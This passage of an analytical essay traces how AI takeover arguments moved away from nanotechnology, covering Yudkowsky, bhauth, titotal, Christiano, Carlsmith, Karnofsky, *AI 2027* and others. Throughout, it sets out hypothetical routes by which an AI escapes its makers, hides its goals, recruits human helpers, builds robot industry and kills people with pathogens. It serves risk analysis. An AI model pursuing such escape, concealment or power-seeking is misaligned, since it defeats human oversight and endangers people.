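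One reader, Thomas Kwa, answered that researchers had already used computers to design tool tips that do not resemble enzymes. The 2026 experiments on silicon support him, because the tool placed its carbon pairs without flexing around them as an enzyme does. An organic chemist who commented on a related essay pointed out that some small catalysts work without changing shape much, and that stiffness can even make a catalyst more active if the stiff parts leave room for the reactants. So bhauth was wrong that controlled chemistry always needs a floppy molecule. But the silicon experiments took place in a laboratory vacuum near absolute zero, so they do not show that the same chemistry would work in a machine that has to operate in open air.

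Another reader complained that bhauth changed one feature of the cell at a time and found that each change failed, when several changes together might work. A machine that ran on electricity or mechanical power, for example, would not have to carry fuel molecules across the wall of its vacuum chamber. The reader accepted that dry replicators might copy themselves more slowly than good bacteria, but suggested that an AI could use altered bacteria to spread and gather material, and dry machines to make things that living cells cannot, such as computers.

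This is a good reply, because bhauth had set out to refute microscopic replicators that are superior to life. bhauth's objections to tiny vacuums and diamond shells do not apply to a nanofactory the size of a desk, which could have thick walls and ordinary vacuum pumps and would never need to divide. The objections still count heavily against the machines in "AGI Ruin", which must survive outdoors and fit into a blood vessel.

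bhauth did not claim that humanity was safe, and allowed that a superintelligent AI might have other plausible ways to kill most people. To those who said that it might find a form of nanotechnology he had missed, he replied that it might also find faster-than-light travel, or a unicorn that grants wishes. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats superintelligence as a reason to believe in any technology whatever. It is unfair to nanofactories, though, since known physics gives strong reasons to doubt faster-than-light travel and no comparable reason to doubt them.

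### How long an AI would need

titotal's investigation, published in September 2023, was more concerned with time. After going through the failed work on diamond, he judged that molecular nanotechnology was "about 20 years away from being '20 year away'". He guessed that at the current rate of research it would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all. Moriarty told him that the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, since nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. titotal also recalled that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

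titotal wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. The 2026 experiments overcame that obstacle, though on silicon. That makes a 60-year forecast look less secure, even if a factory is still extremely far off.

His argument about AI has two parts, and the first concerns simulation. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations, which become expensive as the number of atoms grows. For density functional theory, the method behind the carbon-pair calculations, the computing time t grows roughly as

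t ∝ N³

where N is the number of atoms. Ten times as many atoms take about a thousand times as long. With a more accurate standard method the time grows as about N⁷, so merely doubling the atoms multiplies it by 128. titotal, who does such calculations for a living, wrote that good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. He expected machine learning to speed up some of them without making experiments unnecessary.

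The second part is about delays in laboratories, where someone has to order and deliver parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI could avoid these delays by building an automated laboratory, but that is a huge project, and the AI could not use nanotechnology to do it. titotal concluded that nanomachinery would be a poor plan for an enemy of humanity, and that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the attempt if they looked for it.

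Titotal limited this analysis to roughly the next decade and assumed there would be no intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AIs improving AIs, whereas Yudkowsky assumes there will be one. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo therefore thought titotal had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he added, they would probably have better ways of taking over. The two then compared estimates.

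| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-replicating machine, of any material, could outdo living things | about 95% | above 95%, but perhaps not by much |
| A million superintelligences would build a powerful nanofactory within a few years | about 50% | probably not |
| They would build it from diamondoid | about 5% | not given |

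Both said they were guessing, so the table is weak evidence. Still, Kokotajlo gave diamondoid itself only a one-in-twenty chance, even though he was defending the general idea.

titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed most about experiments. titotal thought an AI working in secret would be held to human speed by its human staff, and that replacing them would take years. Kokotajlo, who did not assume secrecy, answered that the AIs would do the thinking and use people only for manual work, and that with an obedient nation's help they might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal replied that somebody in that nation would surely warn the outside world, and that AIs able to prevent this by controlling people's minds would hardly need nanotechnology.

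As with Yudkowsky's week-long scenario of 2008, the time needed depends on the number of rounds of experiment, which is unknown. At three days a round, a hundred rounds that each depend on the last would take ten months, and a thousand would take more than eight years. If robots cut a round to one hour, a thousand would take six weeks. More laboratories would speed up only the experiments that don't depend on earlier results. Kokotajlo's million superintelligences make it plausible that few rounds would be wasted. But his scenario starts with AIs that already have a nation working for them, so it doesn't explain how an AI with only an internet connection could first gain physical power, which the story in "AGI Ruin" was meant to explain.

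### Static cling

Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023 and broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's answer. He said that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people "panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for diamond. He no longer insisted on diamondoid as the material, but he still argued that machines with stronger bonds than living cells could easily outfight them.

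The new wording started a second dispute. In a TED talk, Yudkowsky had spoken of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", and he had said for years that weak van der Waals forces, or "static cling", hold proteins together. titotal answered in *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds. Covalent bonds join each amino acid in a protein to the next. Weaker forces, mainly hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to avoid water, then fold the chain. In some proteins, additional covalent bonds between sulphur atoms hold the folds in place.

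Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, just as steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He withdrew one statement, that biology "sticks to ionic bonds" and static cling, because wood contains a counterexample. A protein engineer who joined the discussion thought the static cling picture was factually wrong but still useful, since a molecule whose whole shape depended on covalent bonds would probably work over a much wider range of temperatures than a protein.

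Bond energies support part of each side's argument. A typical hydrogen bond has an energy of about 10 kilojoules per mole, or four times k_B T at room temperature, so heat alone constantly breaks single ones. A carbon–carbon bond has about 140 times k_B T, but about 35 hydrogen bonds that have to break together are as strong as one carbon–carbon bond. The organic chemist mentioned above gave the example of Kevlar, whose long molecules snap before anyone can pull them out of the fibre. The weakness of individual bonds therefore does not alone determine how strong a material is.

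bhauth replied to Yudkowsky too, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Large pieces of any material usually fail because cracks spread through them, long before most of their bonds reach their limit. Thin diamond films have broken at stresses of 230 to 410 megapascals, and good wood can match large diamonds in tensile strength for the same weight. A reader objected that a machine able to arrange matter at small scales could prevent cracks and come much closer to the theoretical strength, as spiders do with silk. That is true, and Yudkowsky was writing about machines of about that scale. Another reader asked why strength mattered so much at all. Replicators that had eaten a forest could spread their solar collectors flat on the ground.

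Yudkowsky used material strength to explain why life is not the best that physics allows. Evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful, so it seldom finds designs that need several new parts at once. His example was the freely rotating wheel, which is useless without a bearing. He knew of only three cases in nature. He suspected that enzymes able to make diamond were physically possible but that evolution had never found them.

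bhauth disputed both examples. Cells contain many rotating molecular machines, including several that unwind or move DNA. And the difficulty with diamond is in the chemistry. Each carbon atom inside a diamond has bonds to four others. When enzymes join carbon atoms, neighbouring chemical groups usually steady the unstable intermediate stage, and often two atoms form a double bond for a moment. A carbon that already has three fixed bonds to other carbons cannot do that, so the fourth bond requires a far more reactive fragment. A commenter who had suggested that an enzyme might manage it conceded, after hearing this, that it would be very hard.

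This is the most specific objection yet to the step from wet machines to dry ones. It does not cover every stiff material, but it covers the one that *Nanosystems* and "AGI Ruin" relied on. titotal added that weak bonds have advantages. An enzyme can hold a molecule lightly and release it, whereas a tool made entirely of strong bonds has to tear itself away from its load. Smalley's sticky-fingers objection made the same point.

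### Improved biology

Many of these criticisms apply only to stiff dry machines. An AI that redesigned living cells would avoid them, and would face others.

| Criticism | Reply | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool tips stick to each other or to their load | Choose another reaction or material | Dry |
| Enzymes cannot build diamond | Use a different stiff material, or more intermediate stages | Dry machines that start from biology |
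| Small parts clump without liquid, and tiny vacuums leak | Build a large sealed factory | Microscopic dry machines |
| Iron and other metals are scarce in the wild | Build mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen | Both, since lack of iron already limits algae |
| Evolution has tried most of the useful designs | A designer can change several parts at once | Mainly improved biology |
| Experiments are slow and simulations inexact | Use more laboratories and more automation | Both |

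Engineered germs could certainly kill people, and several readers urged Yudkowsky to talk about engineered pandemics instead of nanotechnology. One suggested a scenario with ten pandemics a month. Another had described an AI that starts a pandemic and rations the medicine to fewer than ten people, and reported that they found this more believable than nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky answered that a pandemic could not replace nanotechnology in his argument. He said an artificial superintelligence (ASI) needs its own manufacturing "before it makes sense for the ASI to kill the humans" who keep its computers running. In 2008 he had only briefly addressed how an AI would replace the human economy. He now proposed that it would use algae, which he described as tiny solar-powered factories that already copy themselves. A superintelligence would take them over and have them build enough computing hardware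 to run on. He accepted that the argument might work without anything "above biology", but feared that people would then imagine a film in which the heroes stop the pandemic.

Starting from algae improves the argument because algae already exist, but they do not make chips. Cells can build a kind of computer, since brains are made of cells, but nobody knows how to make living tissue run a program written for silicon. If the algae have to make semiconductors instead, the argument again requires a step from wet to dry chemistry.

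When a reader suggested that an AI could use ordinary robots instead, Yudkowsky first denied that a moderately intelligent AI could rebuild a collapsed economy with existing machines, then said he expected that a superintelligence could. So by his own account, an AI would not need nanotechnology to survive without people. Nanotechnology would make the takeover faster and harder to notice, which is what had made "AGI Ruin" so alarming.

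### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. One of its three parts tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, with events in quite a different order from "AGI Ruin". Sable escapes from the company that made it and works through the internet and through people who help it, knowingly or not. It then releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots to replace lost workers, and in doing so they build the industry that Sable needs. Advanced molecular machines come late in the story, after Sable has made itself far more intelligent.

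In the 2022 scenario, the AI first gained the means to act in the physical world through a nanofactory. In the book, it uses hacking, persuasion, biology and ordinary robots instead, and Smalley's objections hardly affect any of them. If molecular machines proved impossible, Sable could still kill a great many people and run a robot economy, although it would take longer to finish. The plot also explains who keeps the power stations running, since people do it until the robots can.

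Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one possibility among many, as Yudkowsky had done with the lower bound. They compare people who want to know exactly how a superintelligence would win to Aztecs seeing a European ship for the first time, unaware that guns exist. The comparison is a good reason not to expect an accurate forecast of the weapon, but it is less useful as evidence that the weapon exists, since people who feared strange ships for imaginary reasons could have made the same argument.

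Critics objected to this way of arguing more than to the chemistry. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, criticizes it for relying on parables and offering no theory that data could test. This is a fair description of the Sable story, because no experiment could refute a plot when its authors do not insist on the details. The 2022 diamondoid bacteria scenario was easier to test. Chemists could say which step they doubted and why, and Yudkowsky stopped using the word "diamondoid" partly because they did.

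## Takeover arguments that do without nanotechnology, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, three years before "AGI Ruin", Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*, an account of AI catastrophe in which nobody invents a new weapon. It opens by rejecting the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Christiano expected companies, governments and armies to hand more and more of their work to AI systems because the systems did it well, and he described two ways this could go wrong.

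The first is slow. Machine learning does well at goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, and much worse at the goals behind them, such as safety. An AI that runs a police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them. People grow richer for a while and disagree about whether anything is wrong, but human judgement gradually loses its influence over society's direction.

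The second scenario ends suddenly. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while doing so gains them more of it. Then a war or a serious cyberattack disrupts a few automated systems, their failures disrupt others, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer benefit from it. Christiano later explained that by influence he also meant control of the military.

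Neither story involves nanotechnology. In both, people give the AI systems physical power by putting them in charge of factories, police forces and weapons. Christiano added that if AI advanced fast enough, he would expect something closer to the picture he had rejected. His account therefore depends on AI spreading through the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly capable, much as Yudkowsky's depends on the chemistry of nanotechnology working.

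Drexler also published a long report on AI in 2019, *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He argued that superhuman AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as designing a chip, and need never be a single agent with plans of its own. He distinguished "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". An AI that designs weapons brilliantly has a supercapability, but it has a superpower, in Bostrom's sense, only if it can outdo everyone else, which it cannot do if its rivals have equally good designers. This argument did not require assemblers. Drexler had not given up on atomically precise manufacturing, so their absence does not indicate doubt.

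### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070. People will be able to build AI systems that plan and that understand how power works. They will have strong reasons to do so. Making such systems safe will be much harder than making systems that merely look safe. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power and cause great damage. Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. And that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

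0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The fifth number, 40 per cent, covers AI gaining physical power, the step for which Yudkowsky used nanotechnology. A reader who thinks this step is half as likely as Carlsmith does would halve the result, to about 2.6 per cent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

To support the fifth claim, he listed eleven things that could help an AI gain power, including hacking, money, human labour, political influence, automated factories and new technology. The list does not require nanotechnology. Its entry for "highly precise, rapid, and flexible forms of automated manufacturing" would cover a good industrial robot as well as a nanofactory.

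Carlsmith included the list partly to show how hard gaining power might be. Some research needs laboratories, staff and experiments. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large projects are hard to hide. titotal raised the same difficulties about nanotechnology two years later. Carlsmith also warned against assuming that an AI that outperforms people can do anything physics allows. Yudkowsky comes close to assuming this in his week-long scenario.

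### Two answers from June 2022

Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with much of it, including that there was a good chance AI systems would seize power abruptly and leave people little opportunity to resist. But he wrote that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have transformed research and development.

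Christiano argued that because developers reward AI systems for impressive work, training selects against a system that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to attack. Before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people should therefore have seen another AI do something slightly less impressive. The argument applies only to abilities that developers train or test, and a system might still hide what it intends to do with them. Christiano wrote as though AI systems would one day be able to develop molecular nanotechnology, and he did not question the chemistry.

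Karnofsky had written vaguely of superweapons in 2011, but he later explained how AIs might win without exotic weapons. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, summarises Bostrom's argument about superintelligence and advanced weapons, and mentions nanotechnology only in a footnote that points to another writer's explanation. Karnofsky then argues that AIs no smarter than people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them.

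His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing it would take to train and run an AI as capable as a person. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that went into training could then run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

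or run 317 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and become more numerous still.

Cotra's central estimate of the computing needed to run a copy is about ten times Karnofsky's, and changing that figure alone would reduce the result to about 32 million copies. Karnofsky replies that using all of her central estimates would give more copies than his do, because training would also take more computing.

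A larger difficulty is that each copy can do only what a person could do from a computer. Several hundred million remote workers can write programs and trade shares, but they cannot mine copper. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs would recruit people with money, promises or threats. These human allies would buy property and rent servers to set up an "AI headquarters", where the AIs could run safely and build robots and military equipment. The many copies could therefore do the planning and raise the money, but people, or robots that people had built, would still have to do the first physical work.

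### Scenarios from 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario with specific dates and two endings. In the worse ending, the United States and China let superintelligent AIs direct the building of a robot economy because each country fears falling behind the other. The AIs cooperate until robots can run industry without people, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

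The story does not need nanotechnology, but a writer who leaves nanotechnology out of a scenario may still think it feasible. In 2023 Kokotajlo had estimated that a million superintelligences would have about an even chance of building a powerful nanofactory within a few years.

Official reports are less specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February, defines loss of control as an outcome in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Abilities that would allow this include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. The definition doesn't require a particular weapon or machine, or that everyone die. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and also counts futures in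 which people survive but no longer matter.

Such a definition gives chemists nothing to refute, but it leaves the physical step unexplained. Bengio's group had acknowledged this in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), writing that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". They also noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

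*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that researchers measure early signs such as whether an AI can copy itself without help or resists being shut down. These tests can show that an AI could escape its owners, but not that it could manage without people afterwards.

The economist Noah Smith compared nanotechnology with its most popular substitute in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026). After quoting Yudkowsky's route to a nanofactory, he wrote that a "doomsday virus would be easier to make". He gave no argument for this, but a good one is that viruses already exist and living cells already copy them, whereas nobody has built a free-living dry replicator or knows how a protein machine would make one. However, Smith was comparing them only as ways to kill people. Yudkowsky had refused in 2023 to replace nanotechnology with a pandemic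 because a virus cannot run a power station.

Smith also worried that AI would soon write most of the software in farm machinery and could starve people by making the machinery fail. He ranked this risk lower, because many companies make AI and people could ask one system to repair what another had broken.

By September 2026 the subject had reached the general press. Ortutay and Chan's Associated Press article *How AI could put humanity at risk*, which the Los Angeles Times carried, covers four widely discussed scenarios: nuclear war, biological weapons, an AI that pursues its goal at humanity's expense, and a takeover of the internet. None involves nanotechnology. The closest is Bostrom's old thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories, and the article does not explain how the AI would build them.

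| Year | Text | What gives AI physical power | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *What failure looks like* | People hand over institutions, industry and armed forces | Absent |
| 2019 | Drexler's report on AI services | People use AI services; no single AI need gain power | Not required |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | Any of eleven mechanisms, including hacking, money and automated factories | Not required |
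| 2022 | Cold Takes | Huge numbers of AIs, human allies, then robots | Optional, in a footnote |
| 2022 | *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | AI-run research, possibly armed robots | Possible, but other dangers come first |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Governments allow a robot economy; biological weapons follow | Not required |
| 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Left open | Not required |
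| 2026 | Noahpinion | Pathogens, automated laboratories, farm software | Mentioned as harder than a virus |
| 2026 | Los Angeles Times | Nuclear weapons, pathogens, computer networks | Absent |

### Testing the substitutes

No substitute does all four of the jobs that nanotechnology did in the scenarios of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

| Substitute | Killing people | Gaining physical power | Replacing the economy | Speed |
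|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Yes, possibly on a vast scale | No, since someone has to make and release them | No | Weeks or months |
| Cyberattack | Indirectly, through food, water and electricity | Only over machines that already exist | No | Minutes to days |
| Persuasion and money | Indirectly, for example by provoking a war | Yes, through other people | No, because it depends on people | Days to years |
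| Robots | Yes, if armed | Yes, once someone has built them | Yes, in sufficient numbers | Probably years to build up |
| Sheer numbers of AIs | Not directly | Only through the other means | Office work, but not manual work | Fast thinking, ordinary physical speed |

Pathogens are the strongest substitute for nanotechnology as a way of killing people, though experts disagree about how strong. Substrate's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a reply to Smith from Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on computers and works on AI for protein design. Smith acknowledged that he was not an expert in biology. Ortutay and Chan describe a report by the policy institute RAND, which found that AI could transform the design of pathogens, but in its scenario people still carried out the attack. A disease that kills most people is far more plausible than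 one that kills everybody, since some people live in isolation and others would have time to protect themselves.

A cyberattack can do great damage at once, but only to equipment connected to a network. RAND concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. That could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions. The food supply is less well protected, but grain stores usually last for months, which would give people some time to repair damaged machines or work without them.

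Persuading people is the most convincing way for a program to begin acting in the physical world, because people already take instructions and payment from strangers online. The nanotechnology story also used persuasion, with someone mixing proteins for an AI without knowing why. In Karnofsky's version, the human helpers rent buildings and install servers, which is ordinary work that doesn't depend on unsolved chemistry. But his version needs many more helpers than Yudkowsky's, for much longer, and any of them might tell others what they are doing.

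### Keeping an AI running without people

An AI would need robots to replace the human economy. Smith's essay lists what it would have to control before it could safely dispense with humanity: mining, refining, chipmaking, data centre construction and robot manufacturing. He thinks AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years to come.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the time involved. If robots build more robots and their number doubles every T years, growing from N₀ to N takes

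t = T log₂(N / N₀)

Even on generous assumptions, an AI that used robots instead of nanotechnology would need years rather than hours to build its workforce. Suppose it starts with one million capable robots and needs 100 million, far fewer than the number of human workers, because an economy that serves only computers has no use for farms, schools or hospitals. Reaching 100 million takes 6.6 doublings. If robots double every year, that is more than six and a half years, and if they double every three months, it is about 20 months. Drexler's replicators, which copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, would multiply a hundredfold in less than two hours.

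An AI might attack before its robot workforce was complete. Most power stations would soon stop without staff or fuel, but a data centre with its own solar panels, batteries and a few maintenance robots could keep running. Its chips would gradually fail, and if 10 per cent failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be left after about six and a half years. The AI would have roughly that long to restart chip production, using the machinery and spare parts people had left behind.

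That makes the task smaller than replacing the whole economy in advance. It is still very difficult, since chip factories rely on very pure chemicals and precise machines from many specialised suppliers. Carlsmith notes that AI systems may need very different conditions from ours to survive and can keep backup copies of themselves, but also that people built the world's infrastructure for human use. The backup copies would still need working computers to run on.

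Some of these catastrophes don't require an AI to keep itself running without people. In Christiano's slow scenario, people still run the power stations but lose their say in how the power is used. In Smith's main scenario, a terrorist uses AI to make viruses, and the AI has no plan that requires it to survive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. An AI that accidentally wrecked the food supply would kill just as many people even if it stopped working a week later.

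Yudkowsky's objection to pandemics therefore applies to an AI that intends to outlive its victims. Such an AI would need robots or some form of nanotechnology, or would have to keep people alive to work. The other cases need no replacement economy, but most of them make extinction less certain, because survivors could recover with no hostile intelligence trying to stop them.

### How much warning people would get

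Slower routes to takeover leave more traces. A robot economy needs mines, factories and years of visible construction. It would still arouse less suspicion than the discovery of a secret nanofactory, because people would be building it on purpose and it would look like economic growth. In *AI 2027*, governments order the robot factories, and the AIs hide what they intend to do once the robots are ready.

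Better evidence might come from AI systems that misbehave while they are still weak. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and gives three reasons why they may not be enough. People may correct the behaviour without correcting the goal behind it, for example by training a system to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems will be better at judging when they would be caught, so incidents may become rarer as the danger grows. And some developers may carry on regardless. He compares this to climate change, which continued to worsen even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

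Christiano adds in *What failure looks like* that if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to make expensive changes. Karnofsky expects some warning but compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people move quickly from obedience to open fighting once they see a chance of winning together.

Bengio's group found that AI models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight since January 2025. "AGI Ruin" did not say there would be early warning of this kind. Christiano's 2022 reply suggests that the later stages could still go quickly. He guessed that less than a year might separate a world where AI only does research from one with killer robots everywhere. That is much faster than the doubling times above would normally allow, unless people had already built most of the factories.

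### Why the emphasis shifted

Few of these writers explained why they left nanotechnology out, and many had never relied on it. Christiano and Carlsmith, for example, based their arguments on machine learning and the economy. Much of the apparent shift came from new people joining the discussion. Yudkowsky, who had relied on nanotechnology most, kept it in his 2025 book but moved it from the beginning of the takeover story to near the end.

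Little in the writers' own words suggests that doubt about feasibility caused the change, though that explanation would connect it most directly to Smalley. Christiano objected to the order of events and accepted that AI could reach molecular nanotechnology later. Kokotajlo thought nanofactories were probably possible. Smith did call a virus easier to make, but his essay came seven years after Christiano's first account. The detailed criticisms by bhauth and titotal date from 2023, too late to have influenced the texts of 2019 to 2022.

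The clearest link between the chemistry and the choice of argument appears in an older LessWrong post, *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"). The writer compared molecular nanotechnology to building chosen Lego structures by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. The writer doubted that it was possible, and therefore thought that including it made a case about AI less believable. The objection resembles Smalley's remarks about a complicated energy landscape, but one forum post cannot explain a general change in takeover arguments.

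Karnofsky was certainly trying to persuade, since he wrote that he wanted to make the threat "feel more serious and real". One reader, in *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*, thanked him for making the case to a sceptical audience. Such an audience can more easily accept a takeover by AIs no smarter than people, which was the subject of Karnofsky's podcast interview the following year, as its title indicates (*Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris 2023). The 2014 request for takeover stories with little nanotechnology shows that others had also felt the need to persuade sceptics. This motive explains less about Christiano, who published on a forum where many readers took nanotechnology seriously.

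Progress in biology helps to explain what replaced nanotechnology in these arguments. The full text of Smith's essay, republished in Asia Times, cites a test of difficult laboratory problems on which virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) reports that the researcher Richard Moulange expects AI agents to operate specialised biology software for people within a few years. An AI that helps to design a dangerous virus now looks like a small extension of existing tools. But Christiano had already made his takeover argument without nanotechnology before AlphaFold 2 or any of these results.

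The gradual improvement of AI accounts for more of the evidence. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario needed a sudden source of physical power because it started with a new AI that had no robots and no place in the economy. If AI improves gradually and companies sell every version, later systems will already have customers, money and machines. Christiano made this argument in 2022. Carlsmith wanted to take account of objections that had arisen since machine learning came to dominate AI, and avoided assuming a rapid leap in ability. Smith wrote that he changed his mind when language models learned to write and run software by themselves.

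Even so, Christiano did not get his picture of gradual progress from language models. He described it in March 2019, before they were widely useful, though they later made it familiar and convincing to many more people. Gradual progress also explains the early stages of a takeover better than the last one. It is no reason to doubt that a superintelligence with a robot economy would go on to build nanofactories, if they are possible.

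None of these writers gave Smalley, or chemists' doubts about assemblers, as the reason for leaving nanotechnology out. Christiano's two posts and Karnofsky's post do not mention Smalley. Yudkowsky's decision to stop using the word "diamondoid" comes closest to an acknowledged effect of the chemistry, but he said he made it because of how people reacted to the word.

The Smalley–Drexler dispute may have influenced Carlsmith and Karnofsky indirectly. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped to found. Its 2015 review had left open whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible. Anyone there who wanted a solid argument about AI therefore had good reason not to rely on that technology, though neither man has given this as his reason.
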